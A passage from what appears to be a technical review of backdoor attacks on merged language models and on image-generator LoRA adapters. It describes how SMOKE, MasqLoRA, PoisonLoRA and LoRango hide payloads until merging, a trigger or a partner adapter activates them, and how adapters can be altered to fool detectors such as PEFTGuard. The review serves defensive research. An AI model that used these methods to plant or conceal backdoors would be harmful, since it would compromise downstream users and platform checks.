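The main experiments used a coefficient of 1, which is high. Chen and colleagues defend this choice by noting that developers often add new models to an existing merge one at a time. On Qwen, with one honest model and Task Arithmetic, SMOKE worked 92% to 96% of the time at coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4.

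With simple averaging, the attack became weaker with each added model, as the formula for ν suggests.

| Models averaged | Coefficient | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0% |

The common Task Arithmetic coefficient of 0.3 falls between a value at which the attack worked well and one at which it mostly failed. SMOKE's success in everyday merges may therefore depend heavily on how many models people combine and at what strength. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compensate by amplifying the weights that matter most to the backdoor, but they did not test this.

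Merging more than five Qwen models at a coefficient of 1 weakened refusals even without the trigger. With up to five models, including the attacker's, the merged model refused every request without the trigger and answered at least 95% with it. With six, it answered 24% without the trigger. With seven, it answered 92.5% without the trigger and 93.3% with it. The seven-model merge no longer has a meaningful backdoor because it has lost its safety training. Chen and colleagues suspect interference between the task vectors. They report no merge of the other six models alone, so it is unclear how much the attacker's model contributed.

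### Detection before and after merging

Chen and colleagues tested whether BEAT, a defence introduced in *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), could detect the backdoor. BEAT examines each input as it arrives, without access to the model's weights. It adds the input to the end of a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and samples the model's answer several times.

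An ordinary input leaves the model's refusals of the probe mostly unchanged, even if the input is harmful, but an input with the trigger switches them off, so the model starts to answer the probe too. BEAT compares the opening words of these answers with the model's usual responses to the probe alone, and flags the input if they differ enough. It checks whether refusals disappear because refusals resemble one another, whereas harmful answers vary with the request.

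The usual measure for such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen input without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUROC of 94% means that the detector ranks about 94% of such pairs correctly.

Against eight ordinary backdoor attacks that make models comply with harmful requests, BEAT had an average AUROC of 99.6%. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of untriggered inputs, it caught every triggered one. When the trigger was a grammatical structure, which can change when the input follows another text, the AUROC fell to 93.7%. Using three probes raised it to 96.5%.

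The table shows BEAT's AUROC on SMOKE.

| Base model | Clean base model | Attacker's model before merging | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2% | 50.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% | 57.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.6% | 51.1% | 100% |

BEAT is close to chance on the attacker's models because the trigger does not yet change their behaviour. A better probe or more samples would not help, since there is no loss of refusals to measure. An AUROC above 50% is not proof of a backdoor, because adding the trigger phrase to requests shifted the scores on the clean Gemma and Qwen models enough to produce AUROCs of 71% and 75%.

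BEAT's high figures after merging come from a test in which Chen and colleagues knew the trigger and supplied 100 inputs that contained it. A platform that does not know the trigger could not run this test, and BEAT was never meant to certify a model before release. Based on the result, a developer who runs BEAT alongside the merged model would probably catch an attacker's requests as they arrive.

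ConfGuard, a detector that looks for stretches of output where the model assigns each word an abnormally high probability, showed a similar pattern. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was zero on all three of the attacker's models and between 78% and 87% on the merged ones. Like BEAT, it relies on the model's response to the trigger. Chen and colleagues call the dormant backdoor undetectable, but they did not try to find it by analysing the weights, so their results support that claim only for the kinds of detector they tested.

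Wang and colleagues likewise report that even the best-informed detectors they tried failed to identify MergeBackdoor's models before merging.

### Removing the backdoor before or after merging

Chen and colleagues also tested three treatments that change a model's weights. Pruning removed the smallest tenth of the weights. Fine-tuning trained the model briefly on 200 examples of safe behaviour. CROW, a method designed to remove backdoors, trains a model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer despite small disturbances. The table gives the attack's success rates when the trigger is present, for one merge of a Qwen model and a coding model.

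| Treatment | Applied | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Pruning | Before merging | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pruning | After merging | 25.0% | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| CROW | Before merging | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROW | After merging | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | Before merging | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning | After merging | 25.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

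Pruning and CROW removed the backdoor completely when applied to the attacker's model, but both failed when applied after a TIES merge. Fine-tuning, by contrast, helped after merging, but when Chen and colleagues applied it to the attacker's model first, it activated the backdoor, and the model answered 96% of triggered requests even without merging. Merges made from this fine-tuned model also answered 8% to 63% of harmful requests without the trigger, while merges made from the original model answered none.

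Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training can push the attacker's model so deep into the safe region that merging no longer moves it to the boundary. Their fine-tuning result contradicts this, because training on safe behaviour pushed the model out of that region. The treatments were tested on only one pair of models. No scores are given for ordinary tasks after treatment, so an attack success rate of 0% could also come from a model that refuses almost everything.

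Other small changes had mixed effects on the attacker's Llama model. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary instructions left the backdoor dormant, and the success rate was 0.8% with or without the trigger. The learning rate was a tenth of that used in the Qwen model's safety fine-tuning, which may explain the difference. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, raised the success rate to 91.7% with the trigger and 72.5% without it.

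The quantisation result suggests that a platform could easily test for these backdoors, without knowing the trigger, by quantising a model and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. But Chen and colleagues give no figures for quantised clean models, some of which might also become less safe. An attacker who expected the test could also try to train the model to pass it.

### Combinations that lose safety without a trigger

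Some attacks also depend on combining models or adapters but do not create a backdoor. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* describes TrojanMerge, which alters two language models so that each still refuses most harmful requests but the merged model answers 72% to 85% of them. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a similar loss of safety when a user combines particular adapters.

Neither attack needs a trigger in the input, so a standard set of harmful requests would expose the combined model at once.

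### Why checking the parts is not enough

After BadMerging, the usual advice was to check each model before merging it, as Wang and colleagues note. This advice assumes that merging safe models produces a safe model. That is reasonable when the danger is a backdoor that already works in one of the models, so such checks are still worth doing.

Merging-conditional backdoors show that the assumption is false in general. A behavioural test examines a model with one set of weights, and merging changes those weights. More testing of the part cannot solve this problem. Even a tester who knew SMOKE's trigger and tried it on all 120 requests would have seen the model refuse every one.

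The same problem affects any approval a platform gives a model. The approval can cover how the model behaves on its own, but it does not automatically extend to every merge that includes the model. The platform cannot test all the merges in advance because there are far too many possible combinations.

Both research groups recommend checking the merged model as well as its parts. This is necessary, but finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger is difficult, as it is in any model. The developer who makes the merge also has to do the checking, often with less time and expertise than the platform that approved the parts.

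## Backdoored adapters for image generators

Most of the models that people share for generating images are adapters. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation checkpoints in June 2026 and found that more than 70% were LoRA-based. The payload of a backdoored image adapter is a picture, and the trigger is usually a word in the prompt, although one recent attack uses a second adapter instead.

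### How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt into a vector that represents its meaning in context. A second network, often a U-Net, then predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. It repeats this step perhaps 30 times, usually on a compressed version of the image that a decoder converts into pixels at the end. Early steps mostly settle the layout, and later ones add detail. The prompt influences each prediction through cross-attention layers, where each region of the image takes in information from the most relevant tokens. The key matrix in each layer helps determine how strongly a region responds to a token, and the value matrix determines what information the token supplies.

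A LoRA adapter can change the text encoder, the U-Net or both. Changing the text encoder alters the vector that represents a word, while changing the U-Net's key and value matrices alters how the U-Net responds to that vector. Many adapters come with an activation word, which the user puts in the prompt to produce the new character or style. Sharing sites call this a "trigger word", but it differs from a backdoor trigger because the publisher announces it and the user wants its effect. Activation words still make backdoors harder to detect, since a harmless adapter may also respond unusually strongly to one word.

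Users often load several adapters at once, most commonly by adding them together, according to *Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2024). *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024) tested 480 combinations of two to five adapters from the sharing site Civitai. Even harmless adapters can interfere with each other. In an example from *Contrastive Test-Time Composition of Multiple LoRA Models for Image Generation* (2024), one existing method produced two cats or two penguins instead of one of each.

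### An adapter that changes what a phrase means

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced MasqLoRA, an attack in which the attacker publishes an adapter that draws a particular object or imitates an artistic style, and that works as advertised on ordinary prompts. The trigger is a common descriptive word placed next to the object or style name. In tests, the trigger made an adapter for drawing cars produce a cat, a dog or a plane, and made style adapters produce forbidden content such as nudity or violence.

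Lyu and colleagues tried ordinary poisoning by training standard LoRA adapters on the same mixture of clean and poisoned images, but the backdoor worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on the larger SDXL. They attribute this to "semantic conflict". A triggered prompt is the ordinary prompt plus one common word, so the text encoder represents the two similarly. The U-Net then has to draw a car in one case and a cat in the other from almost the same information, so a training step that improves one picture tends to worsen the other. Liang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their kernel analysis of LoRA.

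MasqLoRA avoids the conflict by separating the prompts in the text encoder. During training, the attacker moves the trigger's vector towards the vector for "cat" and away from the one for "car". The U-Net then receives an input close to the one for "cat", and the base model can already draw cats. If the push is too strong, it also affects the ordinary word "car", and plain prompts for a car begin to produce cats.

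Some image backdoors work without this separation. VillanDiffusion is an older attack that adds its trigger to the end of a prompt. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted it to LoRA with 50 training images in *Customization under Fire*, it worked at most 7% of the time. Liu and Zhang later produced working VillanDiffusion adapters with much more training data. Ordinary poisoning therefore seems to fail mainly when the dataset is small or the trigger is close in meaning to a normal prompt.

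The object backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over the three target objects. The style backdoors succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, depending on the style and the kind of forbidden content. Lyu and colleagues also measured the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, on ordinary prompts. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the backdoored object adapter scored 31.4 and a clean adapter scored 32.4. The small difference suggests that most ordinary prompts produced the right picture. However, Lyu and colleagues did not report how often prompts without the trigger produced the target.

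### What happens when users stack adapters

Lyu and colleagues also loaded up to four MasqLoRA adapters at once on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Adapters loaded | Object: attack success rate | Object: CLIP score | Style: attack success rate | Style: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

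The object backdoor stayed reliable, while the style backdoor lost about 16 points. The pictures also matched ordinary prompts less well. For object adapters, most of this loss came when the fourth adapter was added. For style adapters, it began with the second, perhaps because a style affects the whole picture, so two styles are more likely to clash. Lyu and colleagues give no scores for stacks of clean adapters, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the backdoors rather than ordinary interference.

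Every adapter in this test had a backdoor. A user is more likely to load one poisoned adapter among several harmless ones. Chen, Li and colleagues tested that case with their attack, PoisonLoRA. One version adds a web address or a brand's logo to the picture when the prompt contains an ordinary word. The other produces forbidden images in response to a secret key.

They first merged a poisoned adapter with one harmless style adapter. At equal weights, the web address appeared in 76% of pictures when the prompt contained the trigger, and in 98% when it also contained the poisoned adapter's activation word. When the harmless adapter had 1.5 times the poisoned adapter's weight, the rates fell to 29% and 75%. The activation word, which people normally include when they use the adapter, therefore made up for much of the dilution. It barely helped a payload of sexual images, whose success rate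 fell from 80% to 46% without the word and from 83% to 48% with it.

The payloads for web addresses and logos also appeared in every triggered picture after up to five successive merges with harmless adapters. This result probably depends on the merging method. Averaging the adapters at each merge would have reduced the poisoned one to a few per cent of its original strength, and in a separate test with one adapter, a payload of violent images appeared 98% of the time at full strength but only 8% at half strength. The researchers therefore probably added the adapters without scaling them down. Raising the strength to one and a half times the normal setting also made the violent images less frequent, and they appeared in only 36% of pictures.

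Averaging often removes a backdoor from complete image-generation checkpoints. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found no working backdoor in 10 of 14 equal-weight merges of generators that take no prompt. However, three backdoors made with BadMerging still worked 48% to 100% of the time.

### Two adapters that cancel a payload until they meet

*LoRango* (2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger in the prompt. The attacker publishes two adapters, called Signature and Payload, as ordinary LoRA files that work with standard software. Used alone, each performs its advertised task, such as adding a subject or a style, with no other noticeable effect on the picture. When a user loads both, the pictures change in a way the user did not request.

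The hidden part of the Payload adapter has two branches with opposite effects, which nearly cancel when the adapter runs alone. The Signature adapter adds a faint pattern to the model's internal activations. When both adapters run together, the Payload adapter's signal branch responds to this pattern but its reference branch does not, so their effects no longer cancel and the difference alters the picture.

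A simplified formula for this difference is

R ≈ u · [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

where u is the hidden change to the picture, b is the normal input to both branches, δ is the extra input that the code gives the signal branch, and φ is a smooth, curved function already present in the model. Without the partner adapter, δ is zero and the two terms are equal. If b is 1 and the correct partner makes δ equal to 1, the value in brackets is about 1.11. If the wrong partner makes δ only 0.02, it is about 0.02, and the picture hardly changes.

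LoRango relies on a layer that multiplies one set of activations by φ of another set. The Signature adapter changes one factor and the Payload adapter uses the other. Like merging-conditional backdoors in language models, the attack works only because the network is non-linear. But LoRango also requires a specific pair of adapters, because δ is large only for the matching code.

The matched pair produced the attacker's change in 97.9% of pictures on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the 3,000 pictures behind each figure. The table compares the pair with each adapter on its own.

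| Adapters loaded | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version of either adapter | 0% | 0% |
| Signature alone | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Payload alone | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Matched pair | 97.9% | 98.7% |

The cancellation is imperfect, because the backdoored adapters produced the target on their own in 2.8% to 4.6% of pictures and the clean ones never did. A tester who knew the target could find this difference in a few hundred pictures, but one who didn't would probably take an occasional odd picture for a normal failure of the generator.

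The researchers also made four matched pairs of adapters and tried every wrong combination. The payload appeared in 6 of 1,200 pictures (0.5%). With eight pairs, it appeared in none of the 5,600 pictures from wrong combinations, but each adapter, when used alone, changed its pictures more than in the four-pair test.

A separate experiment removed part of the mechanism that suppresses leftover effects. The attack still worked 97% of the time, but the mean squared pixel difference between images from a backdoored adapter and a clean one rose from 0.005 to 0.071. The removed part therefore mainly hides the backdoor and contributes little to the attack's success when the pair is used together.

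With four unrelated adapters also loaded, the pair still worked 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the target behaviour. In small tests on two newer generators that use transformers instead of a U-Net, it worked in 19 of 20 pictures on SD3 and 16 of 20 on FLUX, while MasqLoRA worked in only 4 and 5 of 20. These samples are too small to give precise rates, and the LoRango team ran the MasqLoRA tests, but the results suggest that MasqLoRA's near-perfect performance on older generators may not carry over to newer ones.

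### Is the partner adapter a trigger?

A trigger usually means a feature of the model's input. A partner adapter is part of the user's set-up, so whether it counts as a trigger depends on what "the model" includes.

To someone examining only the Payload adapter, the partner works much like a trigger. The partner's code is a feature of the activations that the Payload adapter processes, and the hidden behaviour rarely appears without that code. The success rate is more than 90 percentage points higher with the partner than without it. If a word had caused the same difference, it would count as strong evidence of a backdoor.

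When the two adapters are combined, however, nothing in the prompt acts as a trigger. The payload appears in almost every picture, so adding or removing a particular word would make little difference. The combined model therefore has no backdoor by the usual measure. It resembles the language models in TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA, which lose their safety training when combined. *LoRango* itself compares the attack with Colluding LoRA.

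The partner is therefore best called a trigger for the adapter, but not for the combined model. With a secret word, an attacker can leave the payload dormant until it is useful. With LoRango, the user sees unwanted pictures soon after loading both adapters and can remove one, but may not suspect an attack, because each adapter works properly alone and harmless adapters also spoil each other's pictures.

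### Scanning every word in the vocabulary

When the trigger is a word, the change that makes the backdoor work may also make it detectable. Lyu and colleagues measured the similarity between phrases with and without a descriptive word, in both the base model and the adapted one. A clean adapter changed the similarities only slightly, but MasqLoRA made the similarity collapse when the descriptive word was the trigger. They suggest checking common words around the adapter's advertised subject.

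TokenScanner checks the whole vocabulary instead, which for Stable Diffusion v1.5 contains about 49,000 tokens. Liu and Zhang's explanation of why this works starts from how LoRA learns. If the trigger appears in many training prompts, each one changes the adapter in a way that responds to the trigger's vector h. Ignoring smaller terms, the correction to a key or value matrix after n such examples is

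ΔW ≈ −η(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)hᵀ

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the error signal from example i. Multiplying ΔW by another token's vector h′ gives a result proportional to h · h′. The response is therefore large for the trigger and for tokens with similar vectors, and small for unrelated ones.

The scanner puts each token into four simple sentences. For the U-Net, it measures how much the adapter changes the token's key and value, multiplies the sizes of the two changes, and takes the median over the sentences and layers. For the text encoder, it measures how far the adapter moves the token's vector. The scanner doesn't need to generate any pictures, so a scan takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds for one that also changes the text encoder, excluding the time to load the model.

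The scanner then turns the token scores into a score for the adapter. For the U-Net, it divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. The result is 0.25 if all twenty are equal, and higher if the response is concentrated on a few tokens. For example, if five tokens score 10 and the next fifteen score 2, the result is 50/80, or about 0.63. For the text encoder, the score is the largest movement of any token's vector.

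Liu and Zhang compare these scores with those of 200 harmless reference adapters and flag any adapter that reaches the 90th percentile. They need no backdoored examples. Judging by the threshold alone, the method should wrongly flag about a tenth of harmless adapters.

TokenScanner flagged 811 of 840 backdoored adapters (96.55%) and 92 of 840 popular harmless ones (10.95%). The table gives the results for each attack. Rickrolling uses look-alike characters from other alphabets as triggers, and its row covers two versions of the attack that had the same results.

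| Attack | Part changed | Adapters flagged | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | Both | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | Both | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, ordinary word | U-Net | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | U-Net | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | U-Net | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |

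Across all the attacks, the scanner ranked the trigger first 89.4% of the time and in the top five 99.4% of the time. Finding any one token of a multi-token trigger counted as a success, so the scanner did not necessarily recover every complete trigger. A fragment is often enough, though, because most of the fragments and similar tokens that Liu and Zhang tried also activated the backdoor. Lelle found that inputs resembling the trigger also activated backdoors in language-model adapters.

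The list of tokens makes false alarms easier to handle. If backdoored adapters are rare, most flagged adapters will be harmless, but a tester can check each one by generating a few pictures with each of the five suspect tokens and looking for anything unexpected.

Liu and Zhang also tested whether the scanner was merely recognising the attacks' training settings. They trained harmless adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones, and the scanner flagged none of them. They left the secret-key version of PoisonLoRA out of this test because it edits an existing adapter's weights directly.

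The scanner detected one PoisonLoRA secret key less reliably on newer generators. More than 900 similar tokens also scored high, so the response was spread across many tokens instead of a few. Detection returned to 100% when Liu and Zhang summed the highest 1,000 scores instead of the highest five, but a defender facing an unknown adapter would not know to make that change. An attacker could also try to spread the response deliberately, or to weaken it by including the trigger in fewer training prompts.

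LoRango is a more basic problem for the scanner because its hidden behaviour does not depend on a word. If a tester scans the Payload adapter alone, the partner's code is missing, so the branches nearly cancel for every token. Some tokens may still score highly because of the adapter's advertised task, but none can supply the missing code. The scanner would miss LoRango's code and branches even if the tester loaded both adapters, because they are in the U-Net's feed-forward layers and the scanner examines only the text encoder and the key and value matrices in cross-attention.

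Finding this attack requires testing adapters together. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 LoRA adapters trained on Civitai in a month, which would make about 377 billion pairs. A platform could still test the far fewer pairs that publishers recommend.

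## Classifying an adapter as clean or backdoored from its weights

One way to detect a backdoored adapter is to compare its weights with those of adapters already known to be clean or backdoored. This approach doesn't require searching for the trigger. TokenScanner can check every possible trigger word because an image generator's vocabulary is finite, but a language-model trigger can be a sentence, a writing style or a topic, so the possible triggers can't all be checked.

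A tester can classify an adapter without running the model, because the adapter's weights contain the whole change it makes to the base model, including any backdoor it adds. A statistical test on those weights can detect a backdoor only if poisoning leaves a measurable trace that is similar across attacks, absent from clean adapters, and impossible for attackers to remove.

### Singular values and spectral features

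The matrices A and B are awkward to compare directly. Their shapes depend on the rank, and doubling every number in B while halving every number in A gives a different file with exactly the same effect. Detectors therefore use the product BA, which any matrix of rank r or less allows them to write as

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term links one input direction v to one output direction u, and the singular value σ is the strength of that link. The v directions are all perpendicular to each other, as are the u directions. The matrix's spectrum is the list of its singular values from largest to smallest, and a spectral feature is a number calculated from that list.

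Some features measure the size of the change, such as the largest singular value or the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Others measure its shape. Concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of them all. Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum. Raising e to the power H gives the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter. Suppose two rank-4 corrections have singular values of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 17, 1, 1, 1. Both lists add up to 20, but the concentration is 0.25 for the first and 0.85 for the second, and the effective rank is 4 for the first and about 1.8 for the second.

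A backdoor might make a spectrum more concentrated because it links one input feature to one behaviour, while an ordinary task needs many small adjustments.

### Detecting familiar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a classifier can learn to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. It introduces PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, most of them for language models. Most combinations of model, task and attack have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. The tasks include classifying film reviews, answering questions and following general instructions. The backdoored adapters were trained on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. Their triggers are rare words, fixed sentences, grammatical structures and a writing style.

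The classifier, PEFTGuard, computes the product BA for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, this produces 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A small neural network learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers indicate a backdoor, without using spectral features.

Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of the adapters in each setting and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every task, attack, base model and PEFT method they tried. With only 100 training adapters, it still reached 97%. The best earlier detector, which judges a model by its responses to specially chosen queries, reached 88% on film-review adapters but only 51% on instruction-following adapters.

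A much smaller description of the adapter can also work. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of BA are unusually large. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a suspicion score.

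For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to set each statistic's weight and the alarm threshold. They then tested 50 new adapters of each kind and classified all of them correctly. The most informative statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. The two measures of size were the least informative for all three.

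This is hard to reconcile with Lelle's results on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where size was informative and most measures of concentration did little better than chance. The design of the adapters may explain the difference. In the main tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each adapter modified only the four attention matrices of the 21st layer, so the whole backdoor had to fit into those. Lelle's adapters modified 196 matrices, so a backdoor could be spread across many of them. Publicly shared adapters also usually modify many layers.

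Poisoning therefore often leaves a trace, but its form depends on the model and on how the attacker trained the adapter. The perfect scores also come from small tests. If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, its actual false alarm rate could still be almost 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

In these tests, the classifier's training set included other adapters made with the same attack. A platform checking a stranger's upload does not know the attack, the training data or the PEFT method, and new attacks keep appearing. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) therefore call backdoor detection an open-world problem and argue that detectors should be judged on conditions missing from their training set.

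PEFTGuard worked well on some kinds of adapter that it had not been trained on. After training on LoRA adapters of rank 256, it classified 96% to 100% of adapters correctly at ranks from 8 to 2,048. It was also at least 99% accurate on three close relatives of LoRA. On AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, its accuracy fell to 50% and its AUROC to zero. An AUROC of zero means that every clean adapter received a higher backdoor score than every backdoored one, so the two groups did differ, but in the opposite direction to the one the classifier had learned.

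PEFTGuard was less accurate on attacks it had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of four attacks against a news classifier in turn and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was below 65% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in six it was exactly 50%, the score a classifier gets by giving every adapter the same label. The AUROC was between 66% and 99%, so the scores still helped separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, but the threshold for flagging an adapter was in the wrong place.

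Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on an unseen attack to between 90% and 95% by training on the other three attacks and adding two techniques. They used contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent adapters with the same label similarly, and averaged the weights of three trained classifiers. When the unseen attack used grammatical triggers, accuracy was 91% with both techniques, 74% without contrastive learning and 68% without averaging.

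Z-PEFT discards details that may be specific to one attack, with the aim of making transfer easier. It first converts every adapter to a common form. For AdaLoRA, which has an extra set of scaling factors, it includes those factors in the product BA. It then splits each query and value correction by attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. Where the dimensions allow, it also analyses the sum of the query and value corrections. For each block, it records the eight largest singular values and eight summary features in a fixed order. An adapter with a lower rank has more zeros among its singular values.

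For Llama-2-7B, this gives 32 layers × 3 corrections × 32 heads × 16 features, or 49,152 numbers, about 1/22,000 the size of PEFTGuard's input. The program calculates the singular values of BA from a much smaller matrix, whose size depends on the rank, so it doesn't have to multiply out BA. Logistic regression again produces the final score.

Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three attacks from the news task and tested it on the fourth. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those Sun and colleagues reported for their improved version of PEFTGuard.

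| Trigger type left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, limited to 24 hours | Improved PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' tests | Five statistics from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 94.9% | 80.2% | 92.2% | 36.6% |
| Rare word | 92.6% | 82.2% | 94.6% | 44.5% |
| Grammatical structure | 91.0% | 85.0% | 99.3% | 46.0% |
| Writing style | 98.9% | 88.4% | 98.9% | 60.2% |

Z-PEFT clearly beat the version of PEFTGuard that Pitzalis and colleagues trained, but they had time for fewer than three passes through the data. It did not beat the improved version overall, although the comparison is rough because the two groups may have divided the adapters differently. Z-PEFT has a clearer advantage in the computing resources it needs. It took 31 minutes to train, and its features for 850 adapters took up 164 megabytes, whereas PEFTGuard's inputs would have taken up more than three terabytes.

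The last column shows scores for a reduced version of the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which combines the attention matrices into five statistics. The poor scores therefore do not show how well the 20-statistic version handles unfamiliar attacks, and neither does that version's own test, which used the same two trigger types for calibration and testing.

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a broader mixture of tasks, attacks, ranks and PEFT methods. On new adapters from conditions seen in training, the AUROC was 99.9%. It ranged from 88% to nearly 100% when they left one of the news attacks out of training, but fell to 64% when they left out one of the two instruction-following datasets and to 26% when they left out AdaLoRA. Z-PEFT again usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

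Different attacks therefore leave some of the same traces in an adapter's weights, especially when the task and PEFT method are the same, but there is no sign of a universal pattern. The accuracies that Pitzalis and colleagues report also depend on a threshold chosen by someone who knew how many test adapters had backdoors. A platform would have to set the threshold without knowing this, and that is the step at which PEFTGuard failed on unfamiliar attacks.

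### What else changes an adapter's spectrum

A classifier can separate two groups of adapters because of the backdoor or because of some other difference in how the researchers trained them. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) shows how much other information the weights contain. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, none with a trigger. Ten learned to imitate good answers, and others learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Paul reversed the preferences, so that some of these DPO adapters favoured harmful answers and others unhelpful ones.

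The features included the directions and singular values of the corrections. A classifier using them distinguished the good adapters from the harmful and unhelpful ones, and the harmful from the unhelpful, without error. The size of the corrections mostly reflected the length of training and could not identify its purpose, but their shape and direction could.

Paul tested only two to five adapters per category. The DPO adapters also shared one random seed, so they don't show the variation between seeds, which was larger than the effect of poisoning in Lelle's Qwen 2.5 7B adapters. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on that model had an AUROC above 70%, and the best caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones. Testing more clean adapters would not solve this, because the clean and poisoned ranges already overlap.

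Paul trained a classifier to recognise DPO adapters. It failed on adapters made by writing a chosen direction directly into the weights, rating all of them less suspicious than every DPO adapter. But the directly written adapters produced only incoherent text, so the classifier may not fail on working adapters made without DPO.

A detector can also respond to poisoned training that did not produce a working backdoor. The Qwen 1.5B adapters that Lelle trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no reliable backdoor, but all three scored above every clean adapter on the statistic that had perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones. The backdoored AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench produced the payload only 11% of the time on average, but PEFTGuard, trained on other AdaLoRA adapters, identified them with 100% accuracy.

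Flagging such an adapter may still be useful, since its publisher or training data could be malicious. But the result suggests that the classifier detects a kind of training rather than a backdoor. Harmless training can also involve contradictory labels, unusual text or a rare combination of settings. The clean adapters in these studies come from a few standard datasets, often the same ones used for the backdoored adapters. They do not represent the variety of adapters on a public platform, so the claim that clean adapters lack the trace is the least tested part of the argument.

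### Hiding from the classifier

An attacker who knows the detector can adjust the adapter to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of backdoored film-review adapters after training. Adding random noise never made PEFTGuard classify a backdoored adapter as clean. More effective attacks used a second copy of the detector, trained on the same data, to calculate which changes would make the adapter look clean. The table gives average results for some of these tests.

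| Change to the adapter | Detector fooled | Backdoor works | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 79.3% | 64.6% |
| One large calculated step | 92% | 13.9% | 44.9% |
| Many calculated steps, moderate | 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| Many calculated steps, strong | 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

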